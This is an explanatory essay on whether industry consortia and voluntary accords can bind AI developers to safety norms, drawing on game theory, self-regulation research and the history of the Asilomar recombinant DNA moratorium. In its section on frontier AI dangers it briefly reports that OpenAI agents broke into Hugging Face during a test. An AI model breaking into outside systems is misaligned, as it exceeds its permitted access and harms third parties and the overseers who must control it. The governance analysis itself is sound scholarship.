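# Can scientific and industry consortia set binding safety norms for AI?

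## What would it mean for a private safety norm to bind?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was working with its competitors Anthropic and Google on a body that would set safety standards for the most powerful AI systems. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July he had called for an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test such systems before their public release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body would launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight.

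Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to this and accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel". His complaint was about who gets to write the rules. An older doubt about self-regulation is whether companies will keep their own rules when doing so is against their interests. Biologists, nuclear plant operators, chemical makers and internet engineers have all faced that doubt, and their record of keeping their own rules is mixed. Nobody yet knows how AI companies would do, and comparing them with the older cases requires using the same terms and tests for each.

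### Frontier AI and its dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer. At the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field. Meta, xAI (founded by Elon Musk and now owned by SpaceX) and several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, also train large models. The group is small because most organisations can't afford the computing hardware needed to train such a model.

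The rules under discussion address two kinds of danger. The first is misuse. A model that knows enough biology could help someone with little training make a pathogen, and one that is good at finding software flaws could help a criminal break into a hospital or a power company. Hassabis wants his standards body to write benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for such capabilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). The second danger is that a model acts against its operators' intentions, with no criminal involved. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, traces the autumn's push for safety rules to that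 break-in.

### Norms, standards, codes and the bodies that write them

A private norm is a rule of conduct written by scientists, companies or engineers rather than by a government. American film ratings are an example. The Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade group, runs the board that decides whether a film gets a PG-13 or an R, and cinema staff turn unaccompanied children away from R-rated films.

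A technical standard is an agreed specification for how to build or test a thing, such as the USB-C plug on a phone charger. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, a law review article in favour of private standards for AI, Mueller and Yoo (2025) also describe management standards, which cover how an organisation runs itself. Their example is ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. Much of what AI companies have recently promised, such as safety teams, auditors and board committees, is of the management kind. Mueller and Yoo distinguish both kinds of standard from the statements of AI principles published over the past decade. A company can endorse fairness and transparency without knowing what either requires it to do, and it is hard to catch anyone breaking such a principle.

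A code of conduct is a list of norms for the members of a profession or trade. In its code, for example, the Society of Professional Journalists tells American reporters to refuse gifts. A company can also write a code just for itself. The main example in AI is the frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a developer states which model capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.

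The bodies behind these rules differ in how much power they hold over their members. A consortium is a standing group of organisations that agree on common rules or practices and remain independent of one another. In the USB Implementers Forum, for instance, competing electronics makers jointly maintain the specification of the plug. A self-regulatory organisation, or SRO, has more power over its members. An industry runs or funds it, and it both writes rules and enforces them, often under a government supervisor. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that members' fees fund FINRA, which licenses people in the trade, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange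 Commission, supervises it, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* when they describe the model that Hassabis wants to copy. The AI companies' plan so far has no such supervisor.

### Legally binding and binding in effect

People use "binding" for two properties of a rule. A rule is legally binding if a court or a public authority can enforce it. It is binding in effect if those it covers follow it even when they would benefit from breaking it if nobody punished them, because a breach is likely to be noticed and punished.

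Film ratings bind American studios in practice, although no law requires a studio to have its film rated or to aim for a mild rating. Many large cinema chains have refused to show films rated NC-17, which bars everyone under 18, and a film without cinemas earns little. The chains are gatekeepers, meaning that others need their approval to do business. So in 1999 Warner Bros. placed computer-generated figures in front of parts of a sex scene in Stanley Kubrick's *Eyes Wide Shut*, and the film received an R rating.

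New York City's old jaywalking rule, by contrast, was binding in law but not in practice. For decades, the city forbade crossing against the light, but pedestrians did so anyway and police seldom ticketed them. In 2024, the city council voted to legalize the practice.

A rule can also have both properties, and one can lead to the other. Electronics makers wrote the USB-C specification as a private standard, and most of them followed it because customers wanted one cable for everything. Since the end of 2024, European Union law has required USB-C ports on new phones.

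The distinction helps clarify the phrase "morally binding", which entered the AI debate in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI and Elon Musk signed an accord with President Donald Trump. They promised internal controls on their models, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is voluntary, and Duball notes that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. Trump did mention the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but as agencies that would catch people who misuse AI, not companies that neglect their audits. "Morally binding" is therefore not a third way for a norm to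 bind. The accord binds in effect if public disgrace would harm a signer enough, and otherwise it binds in neither sense.

### Four tests

Whether a rule binds in effect is a question of fact, and four tests help to settle it.

1. Coverage: does the rule apply to those who could do the harm?
2. Visibility: can others see a breach?
3. Price: does a breach cost more than it gains?
4. Constraint: did the rule stop anything people wanted to do, or did it only write down what they already did?

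Coverage is the share of those able to do the dangerous thing who are subject to the rule. FINRA's coverage is high because American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. Six companies have signed the September accord, but Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer have not. How much an absence matters depends on the harm. Film ratings remain roughly nine tenths as effective if nine in ten cinemas follow them, but if nine in ten laboratories refuse to release a model that can design a pathogen, the tenth may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A high percentage can therefore make a safety rule look more effective than it is, so it helps to ask who is outside the rule and what they can build. An outsider may also be a free rider, a party that benefits from others keeping a rule while breaking it or staying outside it.

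Outsiders can check some clauses of an agreement more easily than others. In December 2026 the six signers agreed that by the 31st each would form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, and that minimum internal standards would follow by the end of January. Any journalist can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is far harder to establish from outside whether the auditor saw the right models and examined them closely enough. Stan (2026) also points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The laboratory chiefs Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic seem to accept that a company's own word is not enough. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, each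 has published a plan in which independent outsiders test frontier models before release, a break with the industry's habit of reporting on itself.

Price and visibility work together, and simple arithmetic shows how. Let *g* be what a company gains by breaking the rule, *p* the chance that others notice, and *c* what it loses if they do. For a company that weighs only money, the rule binds when

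*p* × *c* > *g*.

Suppose a developer who wants to launch ahead of a rival would gain 50 million dollars by skipping a month of safety tests. If outsiders would notice the omission half the time, the loss on being caught must exceed 100 million dollars to deter it. If they would notice one time in ten, the loss must exceed 500 million. A modest penalty can therefore be enough when breaches are easy to see, but a rule about conduct that outsiders can rarely observe needs a larger penalty than a private body may be able to impose. The loss need not come from a fine. Customers, insurers, colleagues and competitors can also penalize a developer. The gain from skipping tests is small while a company has no close rival but can grow very large in the last weeks of a race, so a rule that held for years may fail at that point, when it matters most.

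A rule constrains only if someone would otherwise do what it forbids. If nobody would, the rule can cover everyone, expose every breach and carry a ruinous penalty, and still change nothing. In terms of the inequality, *g* was zero from the start. Perfect compliance is therefore weak evidence that a rule binds, because a strict rule that works and an empty rule would both produce it. Companies that draft their own rules have an obvious reason to choose duties they already fulfil. If a signer of the September accord already had a team monitoring model safety, its promise to form one changed nothing at that company.

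### Why constraint is the hardest to show

To know what a rule prevented, one has to know what would have happened without it, which is usually impossible to observe. *Eyes Wide Shut* is an exception. European audiences saw the scene without the added figures, so anyone can compare the version the studio released under the American ratings with the one it released elsewhere. AI safety rules allow no such comparison. When a developer delays a model and cites safety, the rule may have caused the delay. But the model may also have been unfinished or short of computing hardware, and the developer may have cited safety because it sounded better.

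An accident-free record does not show that a rule works either, because the worst accidents are rare with or without a rule. If an accident would happen on average once in fifty years without any precautions, the chance of ten years without one is about 82 percent. A decade without such an accident after a rule is adopted is therefore likely even if the rule is useless.

Other evidence can partly substitute for the missing comparison. A record of a plan that someone dropped because of the rule is strong evidence, though people seldom keep such records and have motives to exaggerate their sacrifices. Comparing parties under the rule with similar parties outside it also helps, as long as the careful ones were not simply the first to join. If conduct changed soon after the rule and nothing else important changed in those months, the rule probably contributed. None of this gives certainty, and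 for several of the older cases constraint will be a matter of degree.

The tests apply to laws too, and it would be unfair to hold private rules to a standard that no law meets. Mueller and Yoo grant that private standards are voluntary and that industry may capture the process of writing them, but they insist on comparing such standards with government regulation as it really works. They judge that private bodies have more expertise, adapt faster and reach across borders more easily. New York's experience with its pedestrians supports their method of comparison. But the comparison has to be between effects, and writing a private rule quickly achieves nothing if developers drop it under pressure.

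### The government's part

Very few norms are entirely private. Governments fund the work that a rule covers, threaten to legislate if the industry does not act, supervise the body that enforces the rule, or copy its text into law. Even film ratings, which look purely private, descend from the Production Code of 1930. State and city censorship boards were already cutting films by then, and the studios hoped that policing themselves would keep more censors away. If a rule held because companies feared harsher legislation, it may stop holding when the fear passes, and a copy of it in a field without that fear may never hold. So before crediting the private rule in any of the older cases, one has to ask what the government was doing at the time.

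The same caution applies to AI. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further, according to 李's report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The September accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later. Three American states already have statutes on frontier safety frameworks, which developers began writing voluntarily. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

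Officials are also intervening without any new statute. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) writes that the Trump administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", and Hashim and colleagues also treat official approval before release as the administration's current practice. This makes it even harder to judge whether a private norm constrains a developer. A developer that holds back a model in late 2026 may be following its own rule or yielding to an official, and outsiders may see only that the model has not been released.

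## Why would rivals keep a rule that no government enforces?

Suppose two AI companies agree to run a month of safety tests before every release. No law requires the tests, so the agreement will last only if both companies profit more by keeping it than by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this situation. The table shows company A's profit from one release, in millions of dollars. Company B's profits are the same with the roles reversed.

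| Game | What A does | A's profit if B keeps the rule | A's profit if B breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Keeps the rule | 50 | 20 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Breaks the rule | 60 | 30 |
| Assurance game | Keeps the rule | 50 | 20 |
| Assurance game | Breaks the rule | 40 | 30 |

The games differ only in A's profit when it alone skips the tests. In the prisoner's dilemma this profit is 60, because A launches early and takes customers from B. Whatever B does, A earns 10 more by skipping the tests. The same is true for B, so they face what economists call a collective action problem: both skip the tests and earn 30 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had kept their agreement.

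In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, a company that skips the tests alone gets only 40, perhaps because the risk of an accident outweighs the value of the lead. A now wants to run the tests if B runs them and skip them if B skips them. The game has two equilibria, one where both companies keep the rule and one where both break it, because in either case neither company gains by changing its choice alone.

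An announcement is useless in the prisoner's dilemma. If A believes B's promise to test, A earns 60 by skipping, and if A doubts the promise, skipping is still better. In the assurance game, A's belief about B decides the matter. Let *q* be the probability that A gives to B's keeping the rule. Keeping it is better for A when

50*q* + 20(1 − *q*) > 40*q* + 30(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above one half. An announcement that raises *q* from 40 to 60 percent therefore changes what A does. B, if it expects A to believe it, then does best by keeping its word, and nobody has to punish anyone. The announcement can still fail if A deeply distrusts B, because B would like A to run the tests even if B meant to skip its own.

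Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used the same calculation to identify what makes AI companies more likely to cooperate. They list five factors, each matching a quantity in the example: more trust (a higher *q*), a larger reward when both keep the rule (the 50), a smaller loss for a company that keeps it alone (the 20), a smaller reward for breaking it alone (the 60), and a worse result when both break it (the 30). They argue that drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not race each other to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers already make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. In the table, this corresponds to outsiders lowering the reward for breaking the rule alone (the 60).

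### Which game are AI developers playing?

The best-known early model of an AI race is bleak. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams also feel some enmity *e*, from 0 (they do not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

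*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams push it to 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams brings it to zero.

More recent models let companies respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. In a middle range, racing and pacing (advancing no faster than safety research) are both equilibria. Above that range, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not.

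The middle range of disaster rates runs from (1 − *v*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *v*)*α*, where *α* is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit, and *v* is the speed of safety research, with 1 being the fastest that a company can develop. If *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, the range is 0.5 to 1 per unit of time. Faster safety research lowers both limits and so favours pacing. More lucrative progress raises them, so even a considerable risk may count as low in a rich market.

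The middle range is an assurance game on a larger scale, in which both companies prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. In one worked example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing too. Fudenberg and Koh mention that Amodei called for pacing in September 2026 and that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. If the companies are in the middle range, such public statements may help them settle on the better equilibrium.

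Below the middle range, both companies earn more when both race than when both pace. This is a harder problem than a prisoner's dilemma, because the companies have no common interest in the rule, even if the public does. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same feature in any single round, where two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn only 1 each. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Safety is therefore better for the pair only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent. Companies that estimate a lower risk would have no reason to want the rule unless they also counted harm to other people.

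The answer may also depend on the rule. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for language models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. This is its designers' classification, not a finding, but it is plausible. A company loses little by adopting a common test that its rivals also use, but may lose a great deal by delaying a finished product.

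### How large must the penalty be?

If each rival gains by breaking a rule whatever the other does, somebody has to change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a breach gains 10. If others detect half of all breaches, the earlier condition, *p* × *c* > *g*, requires a penalty above 20. With a penalty of 24, breaking the rule brings an expected payoff of 48 if the rival keeps it and 18 if the rival breaks it. Keeping the rule brings 50 and 20, so it is now the better choice in both cases.

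Rivals can impose one penalty, retaliation, without any organisation. Suppose the two companies compete over repeated releases, each notices every breach, and B stops testing for good once A skips a test. A gains 10 on that release, then loses 20 on every later one because it earns 30 instead of 50. The threat deters A as long as the chance of a further release is always above one in three. Askell and colleagues therefore expect repeated games to be easier to solve than single ones, but they warn that very rapid AI progress would make the race more like a game played once. The threat of later retaliation would not deter a company that thinks its next model will decide the contest.

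Retaliation also depends on noticing a breach in time. Fudenberg and Koh consider a company that can hide a new model for a while before releasing it. For part of the middle range of risk, pacing can last only if this delay stays within a limit, because a longer one lets the cheat build too large a lead before its rival responds. Openness helps where companies can respond to what they learn. In a two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses only once, and the chance of disaster rises from one in two to two in three when the teams learn each other's capabilities. The leader learns only how close the competition is, and neither team can use the information to answer a breach. Even where companies can respond, retaliating in an AI race means skipping safety tests too, which adds to the danger that the rule was meant to reduce.

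### Where can other penalties come from?

The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people who share a pasture or a fishery often police themselves for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, nobody could send more cows to the common alp than they could feed over the winter, and villagers could check compliance by counting the cows. The communities that lasted usually had monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, cites her example of New England lobstermen, who cut the buoys off the traps of colleagues who overfished. Companies cannot lawfully do that to one another, so they need other ways to punish a breach.

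A gatekeeper's refusal can be the heaviest penalty, because it takes away a firm's business. Cinema chains have this power over film studios, and browser makers have it over the firms that vouch for the identity of websites. The penalty works only if firms have no way around the gatekeeper and the gatekeeper is willing to turn away paying customers. A director who can sell an NC-17 film to a streaming service has less to fear from cinemas than Kubrick's studio did in 1999.

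Courts can enforce a private rule if companies write it into a contract. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies wrote a security standard for shops that handle card numbers, and shops accept it in their agreements with the banks that process their payments. A shop that ignores the standard risks fees and, eventually, losing the ability to take card payments. This works when the rule is clear enough for a judge to tell when someone has broken it and when the other party wants to enforce it, but two companies that both profit from ignoring the rule will not sue each other.

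Expulsion hurts a member only if membership is valuable. Lenox gives the example of the medieval Champagne fairs, where a court chosen by the merchants expelled traders who broke their bargains. This was a severe penalty for traders who made their living at the fair. But a company that leaves a trade association keeps its factories and customers, and it can resign before anyone punishes it. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, adds that firms get many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining.

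Funders and insurers can use money to enforce rules. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, requires the scientists it supports to make their papers free to read and can withhold payments from those who do not. It has no such leverage over a company that supports itself through sales. An insurer can charge more for a warehouse without sprinklers or refuse to cover it, and the insurers of American nuclear plants have similar leverage. But the insurer must be able to judge the risk, and its customers must need the cover. Askell and colleagues point out that the damage from an AI disaster might be more than any company or insurer could pay.

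Publicity works through other people's reactions. King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that an association can publish the names of members that fall short or, more gently, show their results privately to the other chief executives. Embarrassment may be enough among people who meet often. Outside that group, publicity works only if its audience can tell a careful company from a careless one and can respond, for example by buying elsewhere.

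After an accident, the public often fails to distinguish the company responsible from its competitors. When gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the shares of other chemical companies fell as well. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to care about their competitors' safety, but it is a poor deterrent by itself. If an accident costs five companies 100 million dollars, split equally, the one that caused it loses only 20 million. The other four have reason to set up penalties for carelessness, though they may prefer to spend the money on advertising. King and Lenox note that a trade association, unlike a fishermen's union, can protect its members by improving the industry's image without fixing the underlying problem.

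The last source of pressure is the threat of legislation. Political scientists say an industry regulates itself in the "shadow of hierarchy" when it does so to keep officials from stepping in. Heritier and Eckert (2008), who studied European environmental policy, argue that the threat must above all be credible. The legislation must also be avoidable, because companies gain nothing by acting first if it is coming whatever they do.

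A credible threat can backfire, however. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer 2012) describes how European transport firms tried to agree on a common freight container. By 1997, a committee led by companies that combine road and rail transport had settled the basic dimensions of two designs. In 2003, the European Commission hinted that it might impose a common container if the industry did not adopt one, and the private effort began to fail. Meyer argues that the threat opened the process to political conflict. Firms that preferred other containers could ignore a voluntary design, but a compulsory one might have made their equipment unusable. The case also shows that self-regulation can start without a threat. It is weaker evidence about safety rules, because agreeing on a common container resembles an assurance game, in which most firms gain from joining once others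 have joined.

### Who joins a rule without penalties?

Without these penalties, a private rule may attract companies with poor safety records, which have the most to gain from a respectable label. Economists call this adverse selection. Membership makes such a company look like its careful competitors, and after an accident it can argue in court that it followed the industry's accepted practice. A member may also take less care once it has the label, which economists call moral hazard.

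King and Lenox found that firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join the American chemical industry's safety programme, and that members cleaned up no faster than non-members. The programme never expelled a member for poor performance in its first decade. This is evidence that meetings, shared values and gentle pressure are not enough without penalties, and it makes signing a voluntary code poor evidence that a firm is careful. King and Lenox suggest that the penalties should come from "informed outsiders", who are independent enough to punish a member and know enough to see when one deserves it. Andrew King later considered a wider set of programmes. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that the effective ones rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the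 more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

### How much protection does partial coverage give?

How much it matters that some firms haven't adopted a rule also depends on whom the rule is meant to stop. Suppose 80 percent of the suppliers of a dangerous material refuse improper orders. A customer who orders it by mistake, say by mistyping a catalogue number, will contact one supplier and correct the error if refused. If such customers pick their suppliers at random, the rule stops about 80 percent of these orders.

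A buyer who wants the material for an attack will try again after a refusal. If he approaches ten suppliers at random, the chance that all ten refuse is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11 percent, so he succeeds about 89 times in 100. Raising coverage to 99 percent still leaves him a chance of almost one in ten.

The calculation assumes that the ten suppliers decide independently. If the first supplier to refuse warns the others, some that would have filled the order may refuse too, and the buyer may get nothing. But a buyer who already knows which suppliers ask no questions needs only one attempt, even though 80 percent of suppliers would refuse him. Partial coverage therefore works far better against accidents than against determined people, who can be stopped only if almost every supplier refuses or if asking is likely to get them caught.

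## When have scientists' own moratoria held?

A moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a kind of work, is hard to keep voluntarily because anyone who carries on can make the discoveries that the others have put off. Yet in July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues throughout the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms), and there is no record of anyone going ahead. Scientists have called for similar halts several times since, with mixed results. AI researchers later wrote their own principles at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA.

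### How biologists came to stop

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object. The call annoyed Berg, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study that draws on interviews with him and others. But he asked other colleagues, found that most of them were uneasy too, and shelved that part of the experiment.

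Two years later, far more people could do such work. At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) described an enzyme that cuts DNA so that pieces from different organisms stick together. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) summarizes the letter this committee published in July 1974. The signers asked scientists to defer two types of experiments. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to other viral DNA or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. The signers also wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical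 research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

About 150 scientists and 16 journalists attended the meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The scientists quarrelled for three days. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now wanted the halt to end. On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what a court might do to them if their experiments made someone ill, and by most accounts this frightened them into agreeing on something. The organizers wrote through the night, and the next day only four or five people voted against their draft.

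The final text of *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) replaced the moratorium with containment requirements that increased with an experiment's potential danger.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions, added to those above |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
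| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of mammalian DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making a very virulent human pathogen resistant to more drugs | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

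Some experiments remained off limits, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. For the rest, the scheme gave biologists a reason to develop safer, weakened bacteria, because a researcher who could show that an organism would die outside the laboratory might need less elaborate containment facilities.

An NIH committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for government-funded research, and the full NIH guidelines followed in June 1976. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in helping to shape the guidelines in both the United States and Europe.

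### Was the halt a real constraint?

Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for an American bioethics commission, reports no known violation of the voluntary halt, and Grace also concludes that everyone observed it. But this could also mean that nobody wanted to do the experiments. A pledge by Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, is better evidence that the halt had an effect. A month after the letter appeared, he wrote to its signers and hundreds of other biologists that he would stop the experiments of the first type he was already doing. Watson later complained that the halt and the rules after it had delayed his own work by a couple of years.

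Still, the sacrifice was modest. The voluntary halt lasted seven months, and scientists could continue recombinant DNA research outside the two restricted types. Grace notes that the committee kept its list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, also suspects that consensus was easier because the field was small and commercial pressure was weaker than today.

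Scientists' incentives also helped. Academic biologists benefit from an experiment mainly by being the first to publish it. A biologist who broke a moratorium would have gained little without publishing the results, and publishing them would have revealed the breach. Almost any breach worth committing was therefore nearly certain to be detected.

This reasoning does not cover careless conduct inside a laboratory, which does not show up in a published paper. In the same years Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, worried about the hybrid viruses he was sharing with colleagues, and the NIH later required recipients to sign an agreement to handle them safely. Fredrickson records that a number of researchers did not comply, so signing a safety rule was evidently not enough to make molecular biologists of the 1970s follow it.

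### The funder's sanctions

Unlike the halt, the 1976 guidelines carried a penalty known in advance. The NIH paid for most American work in the field, and an institution that broke the guidelines could lose its grants. The guidelines had less legal force than an ordinary regulation, and the NIH enforced them by making institutions sign an agreement to follow them. Rules that biologists had drafted were now a condition of a government contract for scientists with NIH money, but they remained voluntary for everyone else.

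The first known breach came within a year. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at UCSF, was racing other laboratories to clone the rat gene for insulin. The guidelines required the NIH director to certify new plasmids, but Ullrich used one, pBR322, that an NIH committee had approved and the director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan attributes the error to a misunderstanding, because Ullrich had heard of the approval second-hand, by telephone. But Cook-Deegan also reports that Ullrich learned at a meeting on 4 February that the plasmid was not certified, and did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March. Ullrich then cloned the gene again with a certified plasmid. His superiors announced the result in May without mentioning the first attempt, which the public learned about in late September from a reporter at the journal *Science*.

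The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists in the field were questioning how the group had finished so quickly under the rules, since a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments. Competitors can be useful monitors, although no outsider seems to have acted on these suspicions for months. The researchers maintained that they had destroyed the bacteria as soon as they realised their mistake, which is hard to reconcile with Cook-Deegan's dates. The university and the NIH investigated and took no further action. The plasmid turned out to be safer than the certified one, and the NIH certified it that July.

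A second case shows how quickly a funder can act. Charles Thomas, a biologist at Harvard Medical School, openly called the dangers of recombinant DNA imaginary. When an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no signed agreement on file for his experiments, the NIH put his grants for recombinant DNA work on hold. It later cleared him of breaking the guidelines, which he had followed despite thinking them pointless, but the missing paperwork alone had held up the work for five months.

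Only one scientist is known to have broken the guidelines deliberately. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He resigned as chair of his department and lost several grants before they were due to end. For three years he had to show reviewers the report on his conduct whenever he applied for NIH money. Cook-Deegan thinks the damage to his reputation was worse than any of these penalties. Cline's more serious offence, however, was breaking the rules that protect patients in research, so his case is only a partial test of the DNA guidelines.

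### Why companies mostly complied

Companies that used no NIH money could legally ignore the guidelines. David Baltimore, one of the organizers of Asilomar, told Grace that everyone in industry still obeyed every recommendation of the NIH committee, and Berg thought that companies conformed better than almost any university. Both men were recalling events from some forty years earlier in which they had a stake. Berg's explanation is still plausible. Companies could afford secure buildings, and those that flouted the guidelines risked pickets by their neighbours and closure.

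Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, tested that sort of explanation against the records of companies and cities around Boston. In 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned from a newspaper that Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium on all such work, including at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It also appointed a review board of residents, among them clerical workers and physicians. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council wrote these rules into the city's public health law and banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment.

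The Cambridge rules, unlike those of the NIH, applied to companies. Some companies in California chose towns that they hoped would leave them alone, but the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and it settled in Cambridge in the early 1980s. It agreed to inspections, health monitoring of its staff and fees. It resisted having to reapply for its permit every year, since the city might then withdraw permission after Biogen had spent millions on a building. Another company, the Genetics Institute, preferred known rules to the risk of unexpected local opposition. It had first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up when 200 alarmed residents came to a meeting.

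Baltimore's claim about "everyone" is therefore too strong. Biogen's co-founder Walter Gilbert moved important cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory, because he feared that the Cambridge rules would delay them. The Californian company Cetus stayed in Emeryville after the town passed its own rules, hoping that nobody would enforce them. The pattern suggests that companies complied where they needed local permits, roads and sewers, and looked for ways around the rules where they did not.

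The threat of legislation, which was credible but avoidable while it lasted, gave scientists another reason to restrain themselves. By March 1977 members of Congress had introduced two bills to regulate the research, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. At first nearly everyone expected one to pass. Maxine Singer, an NIH biologist who had helped organize Asilomar, wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation". None of the bills became law. Berg believes that enthusiasm for a ban faded once people saw that the technique could make profitable products.

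### The rules loosened as the fear faded

In 1977 experts at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from the end of 1978, and by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were free of regulation. Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments with no documented harm to public health.

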